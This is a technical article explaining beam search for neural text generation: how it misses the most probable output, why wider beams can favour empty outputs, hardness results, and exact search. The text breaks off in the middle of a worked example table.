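# Beam search in neural text generation: why it misses the most probable output and why wider beams favour short ones

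## How beam search works and what "admissible" means

Beam search is a method for choosing an output from a model that writes text one piece at a time. At each step it keeps a small, fixed number of unfinished texts and drops the rest. Speech recognition systems used it in the 1970s, and it later became the standard way to produce translations and summaries with neural networks. Beam search often misses the text to which the model gives the highest probability, which is a limitation of the search. In many translation models, that text is far too short or even empty, so a more thorough search can make the translations worse. This second problem comes from the model, and much of the confusion on the subject comes from failing to separate it from the first.

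### The model and what the search looks for

The models in question are autoregressive. Given an input x (a German sentence, say) and the tokens written so far, such a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. One special member of the vocabulary, the end token, closes the output. A candidate output is called a hypothesis: partial until it has its end token, complete once it has. The probability of a complete output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

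P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Long products of numbers below one soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add logarithms instead:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Taking logarithms does not change the order of the outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that the network's final layer never gives any token a probability of exactly 1, so every log probability in the sum is negative. Each added token therefore lowers the hypothesis's score.

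The task is to find the mode, the complete output with the highest probability. There are too many possible outputs to list them all. With a common vocabulary size of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, sequences of 20 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne compare this with the roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

Older translation systems had a shortcut that neural models lack. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains that if a language model looks only at the last few words, it will score any continuation the same way after two partial translations that end in the same words, so the program can keep the better one and lose nothing. A neural model conditions on the whole text so far. It may score the same continuation quite differently after two partial translations that differ only in their first word, so the program cannot safely drop either one.

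### The procedure

Beam search has one main setting, the beam width k. It starts from a single empty hypothesis and repeats the following steps.

1. Expand: extend each partial hypothesis by every token in the vocabulary, including the end token.
2. Score: add the new token's log-probability to the score of the hypothesis.
3. Carry over: put any complete hypotheses already in the beam into the same pool, with their scores unchanged.
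4. Prune: keep the k best members of the pool and discard the rest for good.
5. Stop if the best hypothesis in the beam is complete, and return it. Otherwise go back to the first step.

With k = 1 this is greedy search, which takes the likeliest next token each time.

This invented example illustrates the steps with a beam width of 2 and a vocabulary of *a*, *b* and the end token. For the first position, the model assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, in that order. After *a*, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35; after *b*, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60; and after *a a*, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The table shows probabilities rather than logarithms because they are easier to read.

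| Step | Pool after expansion | Beam after pruning | Best one complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 0.55; b 0.35; end 0.10 | a; b | No |
| 2 | a a 0.22; b end 0.21; a end 0.1925; a b 0.1375; b a 0.07; b b 0.07 | a a; b end | No |
| 3 | b end 0.21; a a end 0.088; a a a 0.066; a a b 0.066 | b end; a a end | Yes |

The search returns "b", with probability 0.21, which in this case is the mode. Greedy search would have returned "a a", with probability 0.088. In step 2, beam search dropped "a end" because it ranked third in the pool, even though it was the second most probable complete output. The less probable "a a end" survived to the last step.

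The stopping rule in step 5 follows Stahlberg and Byrne's pseudocode, and "beam search" below means this version unless stated otherwise. The rule guarantees only that stopping loses no better output still reachable from the beam, because scores only fall and a partial hypothesis therefore cannot overtake a complete one that already leads. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) gives a version that runs until every hypothesis in the beam is complete. It takes longer but returns the same top output if the score is the plain log-probability.

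Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* that two widely used libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq, instead move complete hypotheses out of the beam into a separate list and stop as soon as the list holds k of them. In the invented case, this rule would stop at step 2 with "b end" and "a end" on the list and discard "a a", which had the highest score at that point. This does no harm there, but in other cases the discarded hypothesis could have finished with the highest score.

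Kasai and colleagues compared the two versions on XSum, a set of news articles with short summaries, using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human summaries. The library version scored 34.4, the version that keeps complete hypotheses in the beam scored 33.1, and greedy search scored 34.3. On translation, the version that keeps complete hypotheses scored slightly higher than the library version. Papers that report results "with beam search" often don't specify the version, so a one-point difference between two papers may come from that alone.

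### Two senses of "admissible"

The word "admissible" comes from the theory of finding minimum-cost paths through a graph. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced the A\* algorithm for this problem in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, and text generation fits their framework closely. Each partial output is a node, and adding a token follows an arc whose cost is the token's negative log-probability. Complete outputs are the goals. The minimum-cost path from the empty output to a goal therefore gives the mode, the most probable output.

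A\* gives each node n a value

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost that remains. It keeps a list of open nodes, always expands the one with the lowest f, and stops when the node it picks is a goal. For cities joined by roads, h could be the straight-line distance to the destination, since no road is shorter than that.

Hart and colleagues call an algorithm admissible if it always finds an optimal path. They prove that A\* is admissible if h, its estimate of the remaining cost, never exceeds the true remaining cost. They call such an estimate a lower bound, but later authors call the estimate itself admissible. Meister and colleagues, for example, define an admissible heuristic as one that never overestimates the future cost.

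Beam search ranks partial outputs by their log-probability so far and adds no estimate for the tokens still to come, which in A\* terms means setting h to zero. The true remaining cost is always positive, so zero is an admissible estimate, and Hart and colleagues give it as an example of a lower bound. But this does not make beam search an admissible algorithm, and the proof for A\* shows why.

The proof rests on one observation. At any time before A\* has finished, the open list contains some node on the optimal path, and the f value of that node is no higher than the optimal cost. A goal that is worse than optimal has a higher f, so A\* will always pick the node on the optimal path before it accepts the worse goal. All of this presupposes that the node is still on the list. Beam search deletes everything below rank k, and nothing prevents the beginning of the mode from standing at rank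 k + 1. (That such cases exist for every width is a matter of proof, taken up under "What can be proved about beam search".)

If the search deletes nothing and always expands the most probable hypothesis first, the zero estimate is good enough to find the mode. The theorem also requires each token to add at least some fixed positive amount to the negative log-probability. A nearly certain token adds almost nothing, so text generation meets this condition only with a cap on output length. Beam search loses the guarantee because it discards hypotheses by rank, not because of the estimate.

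The zero estimate becomes a problem once the search discards hypotheses by rank. Two hypotheses of equal length and score may have very different prospects, since one may have an almost certain continuation while the other's probability is spread over hundreds of weak ones. A poor lower bound makes A\* slower because it expands more nodes than necessary, but it can make beam search discard the hypothesis that leads to the most probable output.

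Germann, Jahr and colleagues (2004), in *Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation*, describe the same problem in an earlier kind of translation system, which kept its hypotheses in a single queue of limited size. If the estimate of remaining cost is much too low, hypotheses that have translated only a little of the sentence look better than they are and can push more complete ones off the queue. If the estimate is too high, the search may miss the best solution. They therefore used a separate queue for each set of input words already translated, so that hypotheses competed only with others covering the same words. Neural beam search does this more crudely, by comparing partial outputs only with others of the same length. Stahlberg and Byrne regard that restriction as one of the main reasons it misses the most probable output.

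A pruning rule is admissible if it never discards the most probable output. Suppose the search has already found a complete output with a log-probability of −10. It can safely discard any partial hypothesis at −11, because adding tokens can't raise the score. Stahlberg and Byrne build an exact depth-first search on this rule. The rule compares a partial hypothesis with the score of a finished output, whereas beam search compares it with other partial hypotheses, whose final scores are still unknown.

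Meister and colleagues reorder the steps of beam search so that it skips hypotheses certain to be pruned, which makes it about ten times faster at width 500. They prove that the result is "k-optimal", a term that is easily misread. It means that the result is the same output that ordinary beam search of width k would have returned, which may not be the most probable output.

### Search errors and model errors

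A search error occurs when the search returns an output less probable than the mode. This depends only on the model's probabilities, not on the quality of the output. Search errors are hard to detect because, as Germann and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Wang and Waibel, the only way to show that an output is suboptimal is to produce a better-scoring one. Counting how often a wide beam finds a more probable output than a narrow one therefore gives only a minimum for the number of search errors, since both may have missed the mode.

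Stahlberg's survey defines a model error as a case where the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. Judging which output is worse requires a standard outside the model, such as a human reader or a comparison with human translations. Search errors and model errors can offset each other. If the most probable output is a bad translation, a search that misses it may return a good one, and improving the search can then make the translation worse. Stahlberg's survey likens relying on a narrow beam to offset model errors to fighting fire with fire.

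Most of the evidence on quality uses BLEU, an automatic translation score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed as a cheap substitute for human judges. It counts how many of the word sequences in the system's output, from single words up to sequences of four, also occur in one or more human reference translations. A word earns credit only as often as it appears in a single reference, so that "the" written seven times scores 2/7 on single words if no reference has more than two. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

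penalty = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the total length of the system's outputs and r is the total length of the references. If a sentence has several references, r counts the one closest in length to the output. The penalty is necessary because a very short output can consist entirely of matching words. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the two-word translation "of the" gets perfect precision for its single words and for its one word pair.

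The original scale runs from 0 to 1, but most later papers multiply scores by 100. Scores are comparable only on the same test set with the same number of references. For example, Papineni and colleagues scored one human translator at 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

The length ratio is the length of the system's outputs divided by the length of the references. With one reference per sentence, it equals c/r, the quantity in the brevity penalty. The penalty removes about a tenth of the score at a length ratio of 0.9 and almost two thirds at 0.5. A drop in BLEU may therefore reflect only missing words, which is a good reason to read BLEU and the length ratio together.

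### Origins and present use

Beam search goes back to Harpy, a speech recogniser built at Carnegie Mellon University after a comparison of two earlier systems there. Harpy represented knowledge of the language as a network of states, and according to Lowerre's thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), it followed only a few of the "best" paths through the network in parallel. The name "beam search" was in use by 1977.

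Statistical machine translation, which combined separately estimated models of translation and of the target language, also borrowed its search methods from speech recognition. Search was harder in translation because a transcript follows the order of the sounds, while a translator may translate the input words in any order. A sentence of n words has up to n! possible orders. The queue-based program of Germann and colleagues could not in practice handle sentences longer than 20 words.

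Beam search suits neural models well because they generate text from left to right, whatever the order of the input. Kasai and colleagues trace its use with these models to Graves (2012) and Boulanger-Lewandowski and colleagues (2013). Researchers began using it for neural translation in 2014.

Beam search is still used for tasks where the input largely determines what the output should be. *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing* (2026) treats it as a decoding method for current speech models. Dedicated translation models commonly use it, as do recommendation systems that generate the identifier of a product or video token by token, where the beam supplies a ranked list. vLLM, an open-source library for running language models, includes a beam search function that by default scores each output by its log-probability divided by its length.

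Open-ended chat systems generally sample instead of using beam search. They draw each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, often after adjusting them to favour the likelier tokens. A request for a story has no single right answer to search for. According to *sampling params*, the vLLM library's reference page for generation settings, OpenAI's text completion interface does not support beam search.

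## What can be proved about beam search

### How the mode gets lost

A beam of width 2 can lose the most probable output at the very first step. *BEAR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from recommendation, where a language model generates the title of the film or series a user might want next. The model gives the first token "A" a probability of 45%, "The" 30% and "Bocchi" 25%, so the beam keeps "A" and "The" and drops "Bocchi". But the most probable complete title is "Bocchi the Rock!", at 23%. That one title has nearly all the probability of "Bocchi", while many titles share the probability of "A" and "The".

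For any beam width k, it is easy to build a model for which beam search misses the most probable output. The model has k + 1 possible first tokens. One of them, the good opening, has a probability just under 1/(k + 1). The other k, the decoys, share the rest equally, so each has a probability just above 1/(k + 1). After the good opening, nearly all the probability goes to a single continuation, while after a decoy, two continuations get half each. The most probable output therefore begins with the good opening and is nearly twice as probable as any other. But the good opening ranks last at the first step, and the beam keeps only k tokens, so beam search drops it.

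Yang and colleagues also state that an output can survive a beam of width k only if each of its tokens is among the k likeliest next tokens at its position. If a token ranks lower, at least k other continuations of the same partial output score higher, which is enough to fill the beam. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because hypotheses with other beginnings compete for the same places. In the previous section's invented example, "a end" met the condition at both steps and still dropped out of a beam of width 2. The section "Beam search checked against a complete ranking" covers how often real recommendation models violate the condition.

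### A wider beam can return a less probable output

A wider beam can return a less probable output than a narrower one, even though probability is what the search is meant to maximize.

In one example model, the first token is A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4, or one of ten others with probability 0.01 each. After A, the next token is x with probability 0.3, which ends the output, or one of ten others with probability 0.07 each. After B, the next token is y or z with probability 0.5 each, followed by one of ten equally likely third tokens, and then the output ends. The most probable output is "A x", with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Each output that begins with B has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02.

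| Width | Beam after step 1 | Beam after step 2 | Probability of the output returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A x | 0.15 |
| 2 | A; B | B y; B z | 0.02 |
| 3 | A; B; one of the ten others | B y; B z; A x | 0.15 |

At width 1, the search expands only A and finds the mode by luck. At width 2, it also expands B, whose two continuations, "B y" and "B z", have probability 0.20 each and push out "A x" at 0.15. Neither has a probable continuation, but this becomes clear only after "A x" has been dropped. At width 3, the search keeps all three.

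Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022), in *Beam Search*, describe the same effect in general search problems and call hypotheses like "B y" cuckoo nodes, after the chick that pushes the other eggs out of the nest. To see how common the effect is, they ran beam search on 100 standard instances of the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. They tried every width from 30 to 1,000 and called a width ill-behaved if it gave a worse solution than the width one smaller. On average, 30% of the widths were ill-behaved, ranging from 5% to 44% across instances. Wider beams still tended to give better solutions, but adding a single place to the beam did not reliably help.

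The rate depends heavily on the problem. Lemons, Linares López and colleagues later compared all pairs of widths from 1 to 1,000 in *Trading Monotonicity for Cost in Beam Search*, using a score that is 1.00 when a wider beam never gives a worse solution. Ordinary beam search scored 0.76 on the 15-puzzle but 1.00 on a puzzle that requires sorting a stack of 20 pancakes by flipping the top part over. Neither figure can be applied to text models.

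The 2022 paper also presents a fix, an algorithm called monobeam. It numbers the places in the beam and fills them in order. Place 1 takes the best continuation of the hypothesis that held place 1 before. Place 2 takes the best of the leftover continuations and those of the hypothesis that held place 2, and so on. A hypothesis in place 5 can therefore affect only place 5 and later places. Lemons and colleagues prove by induction that adding a place at the end leaves the contents of all the others unchanged at every step. Monobeam also keeps searching after it finds a first solution, until nothing in the beam could lead to a better one. Given an admissible estimate of the remaining cost, width k + 1 then never returns a worse solution than width k.

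In the example above, monobeam of width 2 keeps "A x" in place 1 and puts "B y" in place 2, and it returns the output with probability 0.15. Place 1 on its own is greedy search, so for text generation the guarantee implies that monobeam's output is never less probable than the greedy output. Ordinary beam search has no such guarantee, as the row for width 2 shows.

The strict selection rule behind monobeam's guarantee does not always keep the k best hypotheses from the whole pool, so at a given width monobeam can return a worse result than ordinary beam search. The later paper tests hybrids that fill only part of the beam by this rule, and these often found better solutions than the fully strict version.

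### A width that is always enough

There is one guarantee that ordinary beam search does have. Let p be the probability of the mode. At any step the pool holds partial hypotheses of equal length and perhaps some shorter complete ones. None of them is the beginning of another, so no finished output can start with two of them. They are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. At most 1/p of them can therefore have a probability of p or more. Every beginning of the mode has at least p, because further tokens can only lower the probability. It follows that the beginning of the mode always ranks within the first 1/p places, and a beam of width

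k ≥ 1/p

never drops it.

The search can't stop too early either. It stops when the leading hypothesis is complete. As long as some beginning of the mode is in the beam, the leader has a probability of at least p. No complete output has a probability above p, so a complete leader is either the mode or tied with it.

Whether the search stops at all depends on the model. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) give the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads, every later toss is heads. After tails, the next toss is tails or the sequence ends, with equal probability. Finite sequences have a total probability of only one half, and the other half goes to an endless run of heads. The mode is a single tails, with probability 0.25. A beam of width 4 keeps it, as the bound guarantees, but the probability of the growing run of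 heads stays at 0.5, so the stopping rule never applies. Theorists call a model consistent, or tight, if all its probability goes to finite outputs. In a consistent model, the total probability of unfinished sequences shrinks towards zero as length grows, so all partial hypotheses eventually fall below p and the search stops. Practical programs also set a maximum length.

The bound can hardly be improved. In the model with k decoys, the mode has a probability just below 1/(k + 1), and beam search misses it at width k but finds it at width k + 1. Knowing p alone is therefore not enough to guarantee success with a noticeably narrower beam.

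This width is impractically large for long outputs. Suppose each token of the mode has a probability of 0.7. The bound gives a width of 36 for a mode of 10 tokens, which is practical, but about 7,500 for 25 tokens and about 3 × 10¹⁵ for 100 tokens. The network would have to run once for each hypothesis at every step. A narrower beam may well find the mode anyway, since the bound covers the worst arrangement of competing hypotheses, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

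de la Higuera and Oncina (2013), in *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine*, use the same counting argument for a simpler kind of model, which moves at random among a fixed number of states and emits a letter at each move. They build an exact algorithm whose running time grows as a power of 1/p. They also prove that probable strings must be short. In a machine with n states, a string with probability p has at most (n + 1)²/p letters, so the algorithm needs no length limit from the user. In their experiments it coped with modes of probability around 10⁻⁶. For a language model with a large vocabulary, they estimate that the most probable string of length 10 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, far out of reach.

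That estimate is too pessimistic for translation, where the input greatly narrows the choice. Even so, trained translation models spread their probability widely. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that the outputs of a beam of width 5 together held 14.6% of the model's probability, and those of width 200 held 22.4%, so the extra 195 outputs added only about 0.04% each. The share also varies greatly between inputs. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), the distinct translations among 1,000 random samples held between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, but they held nearly all of it for some sentences and barely any for others. When a handful of translations hold most of a sentence's probability, the guarantee needs only a small beam. For some sentences with the flattest distributions, no translation stood out among the 1,000 samples, and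 the bound is of no practical use.

### A model for which every wide beam returns nothing

The discussion so far has treated finding the mode as success. But De la Higuera and Oncina mention in passing that the mode of a language model built from counts of short word sequences is often the empty string. A small model shows how this can happen and why a narrow beam hides it.

At the first step the model offers two ordinary tokens, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.39, and the end token with 0.01. At every later step it offers two ordinary tokens with 0.60 and 0.40. Every non-empty output ends after exactly ten tokens. There are 1,024 such sentences, and the most probable one takes the likelier token each time:

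0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.00605

The empty output is the mode, with a probability of 0.01. The model gives the other 99% of its probability to full sentences, but this is divided among 1,024 of them, so each has less than 0.001 on average. Random sampling would produce an empty output only about once in a hundred draws.

The result of beam search depends on whether the empty output stays in the beam. The empty output is complete after the first step, so its score stays at 0.01 while the scores of partial sentences fall. The table shows how many partial sentences still score higher than it at each step.

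| Step | Most probable partial sentence | Partial sentences above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 31 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 42 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 29 |
| 8 | 0.017 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.0101 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0060 | 0 |

The number of partial sentences more probable than the empty output grows at first, because the total number of partial sentences doubles with each token. It then falls, because each partial sentence becomes less probable as it gets longer. It peaks at 42 at step 6.

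With a width k of 42 or less, at least k partial sentences are more probable than the empty output at some step, so the search discards it. The most probable sentence ranks first among the partial ones at every step, so it stays in the beam at any width, and the search returns it. With a width of 43 or more, the empty output always keeps a place. At step 10, the last partial sentence that was more probable than the empty output has fallen below 0.01. The empty output is now the most probable candidate and is complete, so the search stops and returns it.

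Widths 1 to 42 all return the same ten-token sentence, and every width from 43 upwards returns no text. Tests at widths 5, 10 and 20 would not reveal the problem. The earlier bound guarantees that beam search finds the mode only at widths of 100 or more, but in this example the output already changes at 43.

In this example the search works correctly, since the wider beam finds an output with probability 0.01 instead of 0.006. The result is useless because of how the model distributes probability. In the earlier example, by contrast, widening the beam from 1 to 2 introduced a search error.

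Longer sentences make the problem worse and harder to detect. With twenty tokens instead of ten, the most probable full sentence has a probability of about 0.00004, so an end token with probability 0.0001 at the first step is enough to make the empty output the most probable output. If the other two first tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.3999, the number of partial sentences more probable than the empty output peaks at 4,096, at step 13. Beam search would therefore return a full sentence at every width up to 4,096 and the empty output at any greater width.

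Practitioners knew about the milder form of this early on. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, notes that multiplying probabilities favours short sentences and that larger beams are better at finding them. The arithmetic does not explain why a trained model should give the end token a probability as high as 0.01 at the first step. "Training experiments on the cause of short outputs" covers that question.

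### Why no fast method works for every model

Even a cleverer method than beam search is very unlikely to find the mode quickly in every case. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding the mode of an autoregressive model is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems in a time that grows only as a power of their size, and most researchers believe there is none.

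The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, SAT, into a text model. The puzzle is to determine whether some choice of values for m true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true. Checking one choice is easy, but there are 2ᵐ of them. Pachet and Roy use the formula to build a model that generates text as follows.

1. For each of the first m tokens, it writes 0 or 1 with probability ½, regardless of what came before. These tokens stand for a choice of values, and every choice has probability 2⁻ᵐ.
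2. If the choice makes the formula true, the next token is the end token, with probability 1. The complete output keeps the full 2⁻ᵐ.
3. If the choice makes the formula false, the next token is one of two filler tokens, with probability ½ each, and then the output ends. Each such output has only half of 2⁻ᵐ.

If at least one choice of values makes the formula true, the mode must contain such a choice, since every other output is half as probable. If none does, all outputs are equally probable and all contain a filler token. So anyone who can find the mode can tell whether the formula can be made true by looking at token m + 1.

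For example, the formula "at least one of v₁ and v₂ is true, and at least one is false" holds when exactly one of the two variables is true. The model gives the outputs 01 and 10 a probability of ¼ each. The choices 00 and 11 are each split into two outputs with probability ⅛. The outputs 01 and 10 are therefore tied as the mode, and both satisfy the formula.

On such a model, beam search has no basis for choosing which k partial outputs to keep, because all those of the same length are exactly tied up to step m. If only one choice of values makes the formula true, the mode has probability 2⁻ᵐ, and the beam needs width 2ᵐ to be sure of keeping it, which matches the bound 1/p.

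Pachet and Roy show that finding the most probable output remains NP-hard even when the length is fixed in advance by requiring the end token at a given position. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs of a given length is at least as hard as counting the assignments of values that make a Boolean formula true. But deciding whether some output of a given length reaches a given probability is no harder than SAT, the problem of deciding whether any such assignment exists. This is because a proposed output is easy to check by multiplying its token probabilities.

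A model that checks logical formulas is an unusual text model, and a real network never gives a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) avoid both objections in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* by studying an actual network design. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Chen and colleagues study simple single-layer ones that give every token a positive probability.

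No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether any output has a probability above a given threshold. The proof relies on the fact that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Chen and colleagues build a network that runs an arbitrary program inside its hidden state, one instruction per token. The probability of the end token shrinks towards zero while the program runs and rises once it halts. The empty output has a probability just under 0.12 either way. If the program never halts, no output has a probability above 0.12, but if it halts, some output, roughly three times as long as the program's run, has a probability of at least 0.25. A method for deciding whether any output exceeds 0.12 would therefore solve the halting problem.

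When the program never halts, this network is not consistent, and more than 85% of its probability goes to endless outputs. For consistent networks, a brute-force search can determine whether any output has a probability above the threshold c. The search lists all outputs in some order and adds up their probabilities. It returns "yes" when it finds an output above c, or "no" when the total passes 1 − c, since too little probability then remains for any other output to exceed c. The search always ends, but it may take extremely long, since no computable function of the network's size limits the length of its most probable output, as Chen and colleagues prove.

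Finding the most probable output becomes NP-complete if its length is limited to some power of the network's size. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee to come arbitrarily close to the best probability. Training doesn't guarantee consistency, either. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer network, trained on the single string "a", that still gives endless outputs positive probability after training has converged.

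Current language models are mostly transformers, which look back at all earlier tokens directly instead of carrying a single hidden state forward. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) finds a similar pattern for a related question, whether there is any text that a given transformer accepts. This is undecidable in general, but becomes decidable, though still hard, when the input length is limited. It is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, where a limit of n takes n symbols. Fixed-precision arithmetic, which real computers use, has an effect similar to a length limit. These results are about accepting inputs rather than writing probable outputs, so they support the results on text generation only by analogy.

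Some models allow an efficient search that always finds the most probable output. In a Markov model, the next token depends only on the last few, so the program can use the shortcut from older translation systems: of two partial outputs with the same length and ending, it keeps only the more probable. If the next token depends only on the last one, this leaves one partial output per vocabulary item at each step. For outputs of n tokens and a vocabulary of V, the search takes about n × V² additions, although there are Vⁿ possible outputs. This method, called dynamic programming, discards partial outputs at every step, as beam search does, but only when it keeps a more probable one that can continue in the same ways with the same probabilities.

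The computation this method needs grows quickly when the model depends on more previous tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model that depends on the last token has 32,000 situations to distinguish, and one that depends on the last two has about a billion. A transformer with a limited context is, strictly speaking, also a Markov model, but with a context of just 20 tokens it has 10⁹⁰ situations, the same number that made listing all outputs impossible. *Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), which fills gaps in the note sequences of Indian ragas, makes the same practical distinction. It uses exact search for its Markov models and recommends beam search, labelled as an approximation, only where no finite memory can replace the whole history.

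### Guiding the beam with an estimate of what comes next

Beam search ignores how a partial output might continue, so a natural remedy is to rank partial outputs by a value function, which estimates how well each will turn out. Whether this helps depends on exactly what the function estimates.

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study how to find the complete output with the highest reward. Suppose the value of a partial output is the reward of its best possible completion. Then beam search works at any width, even 1, because it only has to follow the highest value. In practice, people usually estimate the average reward when the model completes the text at random, since a program can learn this average from sample completions. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even a perfectly accurate average can make beam search miss the output with the highest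 reward.

The example uses strings of H zeros and ones, where H is even and the model picks each digit by a fair coin toss. The reward is 1 for a string that starts with 0 and has all zeros in its second half, 2^(1−H/2) for any string that starts with 1, and 0 for all other strings.

With H = 40, the consolation prize is about 0.0000019. A partial string that starts with 0 earns the full reward only if the last 20 digits are all zeros, so its average reward is about 0.00000095, half as much. Up to the halfway point, every partial string that starts with 1 therefore ranks above every one that starts with 0. At the halfway point, 2¹⁹ = 524,288 strings start with 1. A beam of that width or less holds only those strings, so the search ends with the consolation prize. In general, the beam must be wider than 2^(H/2−1), a threshold that doubles with every two digits of length. Drawing strings at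 random in proportion to their reward gives a much higher average reward, at least ⅓.

In a second example, Rohatgi and colleagues raise the consolation prize to ½ and use a value function that gives more weight to the best completions. Beam search still needs the same width. They add that beam search beats sampling on other problems, so the examples don't show that sampling is better overall.

If the reward is the output's probability, anyone who could quickly compute the value of a prefix's best completion could also find the mode quickly, by greedy search. Pachet and Roy's hardness proof shows that no fast method exists for models in general unless SAT can also be solved quickly.

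Another approach is to ask for which models beam search provably works. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a version for reasoning tasks. This version ranks partial answers by log-probability, which it estimates from samples because it can't read the model's probabilities directly. A separate reward model then chooses among the k finished answers. The goal is to find the correct answer, which need not be the most probable one. The guarantee assumes that at every length, the average log-probability per token of the beginning of the correct answer exceeds that of every other partial answer by a fixed margin.

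That assumption is strong because it requires the beginning of the correct answer to rank first at every step, so greedy search with exact probabilities would find it too. The "Bocchi" example fails the condition at the first token, where the right opening ranks third. He and colleagues prove that their condition can't simply be dropped by giving a model on which beam search with width 1 loses the correct answer with probability at least ¾, however many samples it draws.

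Theorems by He and colleagues also cover errors in the estimated probabilities. A rare token that appears once in N samples gets an estimated probability of 1/N, which may be far too high. With a large vocabulary, there are enough such tokens to crowd out the right one. They construct a case in which the right token has probability 1/C at each step, and a search using C²/16 samples per partial answer still loses the correct answer at least half the time. For a token with a probability of 1%, that is 625 samples. Discarding tokens whose estimated probability falls below a threshold reduces the number of samples needed to roughly a multiple of C. The construction requires C to be at least 50 and far below the fourth root of the vocabulary size, so the vocabulary must have well over six million tokens, far more than ordinary text models have.

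### From worst cases to trained models

None of these proofs is about a particular trained model. NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works for every model in a family, and these families include models built to encode logic puzzles. Chen and colleagues take their results as some justification for using greedy and beam search in practice. The results are a fair reason not to wait for a perfect algorithm, but they are not evidence that the most probable output is hard to find when a trained model translates an ordinary German sentence.

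The bound 1/p even suggests that the mode may often be easy to find, because the short outputs that make it useless also make the search easier. A beam of width 100 is wide enough to find an empty output with probability 0.01, however long a proper translation would be. Exact search with the admissible pruning rule benefits too. The ten-token model above has 2,046 partial sentences of one to ten tokens, and a search that starts with the score of the empty output can ignore all but 142 of them. If the mode were a good long sentence with a probability of 10⁻⁸, this rule would remove far fewer candidates.

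In practice, search seems to be harder when the task allows more varied outputs. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) examined trained models for translation and for grammar correction, where most of the output is copied from the input. On tasks with more of this uncertainty, greedy search made more search errors and exact search took more effort. The n outputs of a beam search also had almost as much total probability as the n most probable outputs, which exact search found. So on these trained models, a beam search that misses the mode usually still finds outputs that are nearly as probable, which the worst-case results would not lead one to expect.

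## Exact search: what the models' most probable outputs are

A translation model's mode, its most probable output, may be a good translation or an empty string. Beam search can't show which, because it may miss the mode. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne found the modes of several models with exact search, which cannot miss them. Earlier work had only estimated the number of search errors, for instance from lists of the best candidates in a beam.

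### A search that drops only hopeless branches

The search is depth-first, so it follows one partial output as far as it can before trying another. It relies on every added token lowering the log-probability.

1. Run ordinary beam search and take the log-probability of its result as the bound γ.
2. Extend the current partial output by one token, trying the end token before all others.
3. If the new hypothesis scores below γ, drop it together with everything that could follow it.
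4. If it is complete and scores above γ, record it as the best so far and raise γ to its score.
5. If it is still partial, extend it in turn. When a partial output has no untried extensions left, go back to the one before it.

When the search has no branches left to try, the best output it has found is the mode. The search tries the end token first in step 2 because finding a complete output early raises the bound sooner, which rules out more branches.

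To apply the rule to the invented two-letter model from the first section, suppose the search starts from the greedy output "a a", which has probability 0.088.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Bound at that point | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| end | 0.10 | 0.088 | Record; bound becomes 0.10 |
| a | 0.55 | 0.10 | Extend |
| a end | 0.1925 | 0.10 | Record; bound becomes 0.1925 |
| a a | 0.22 | 0.1925 | Extend |
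| a a end; a a a; a a b | 0.088; 0.066; 0.066 | 0.1925 | Drop all three |
| a b | 0.1375 | 0.1925 | Drop |
| b | 0.35 | 0.1925 | Extend |
| b end | 0.21 | 0.1925 | Record; bound becomes 0.21 |
| b a; b b | 0.07; 0.07 | 0.21 | Drop both |

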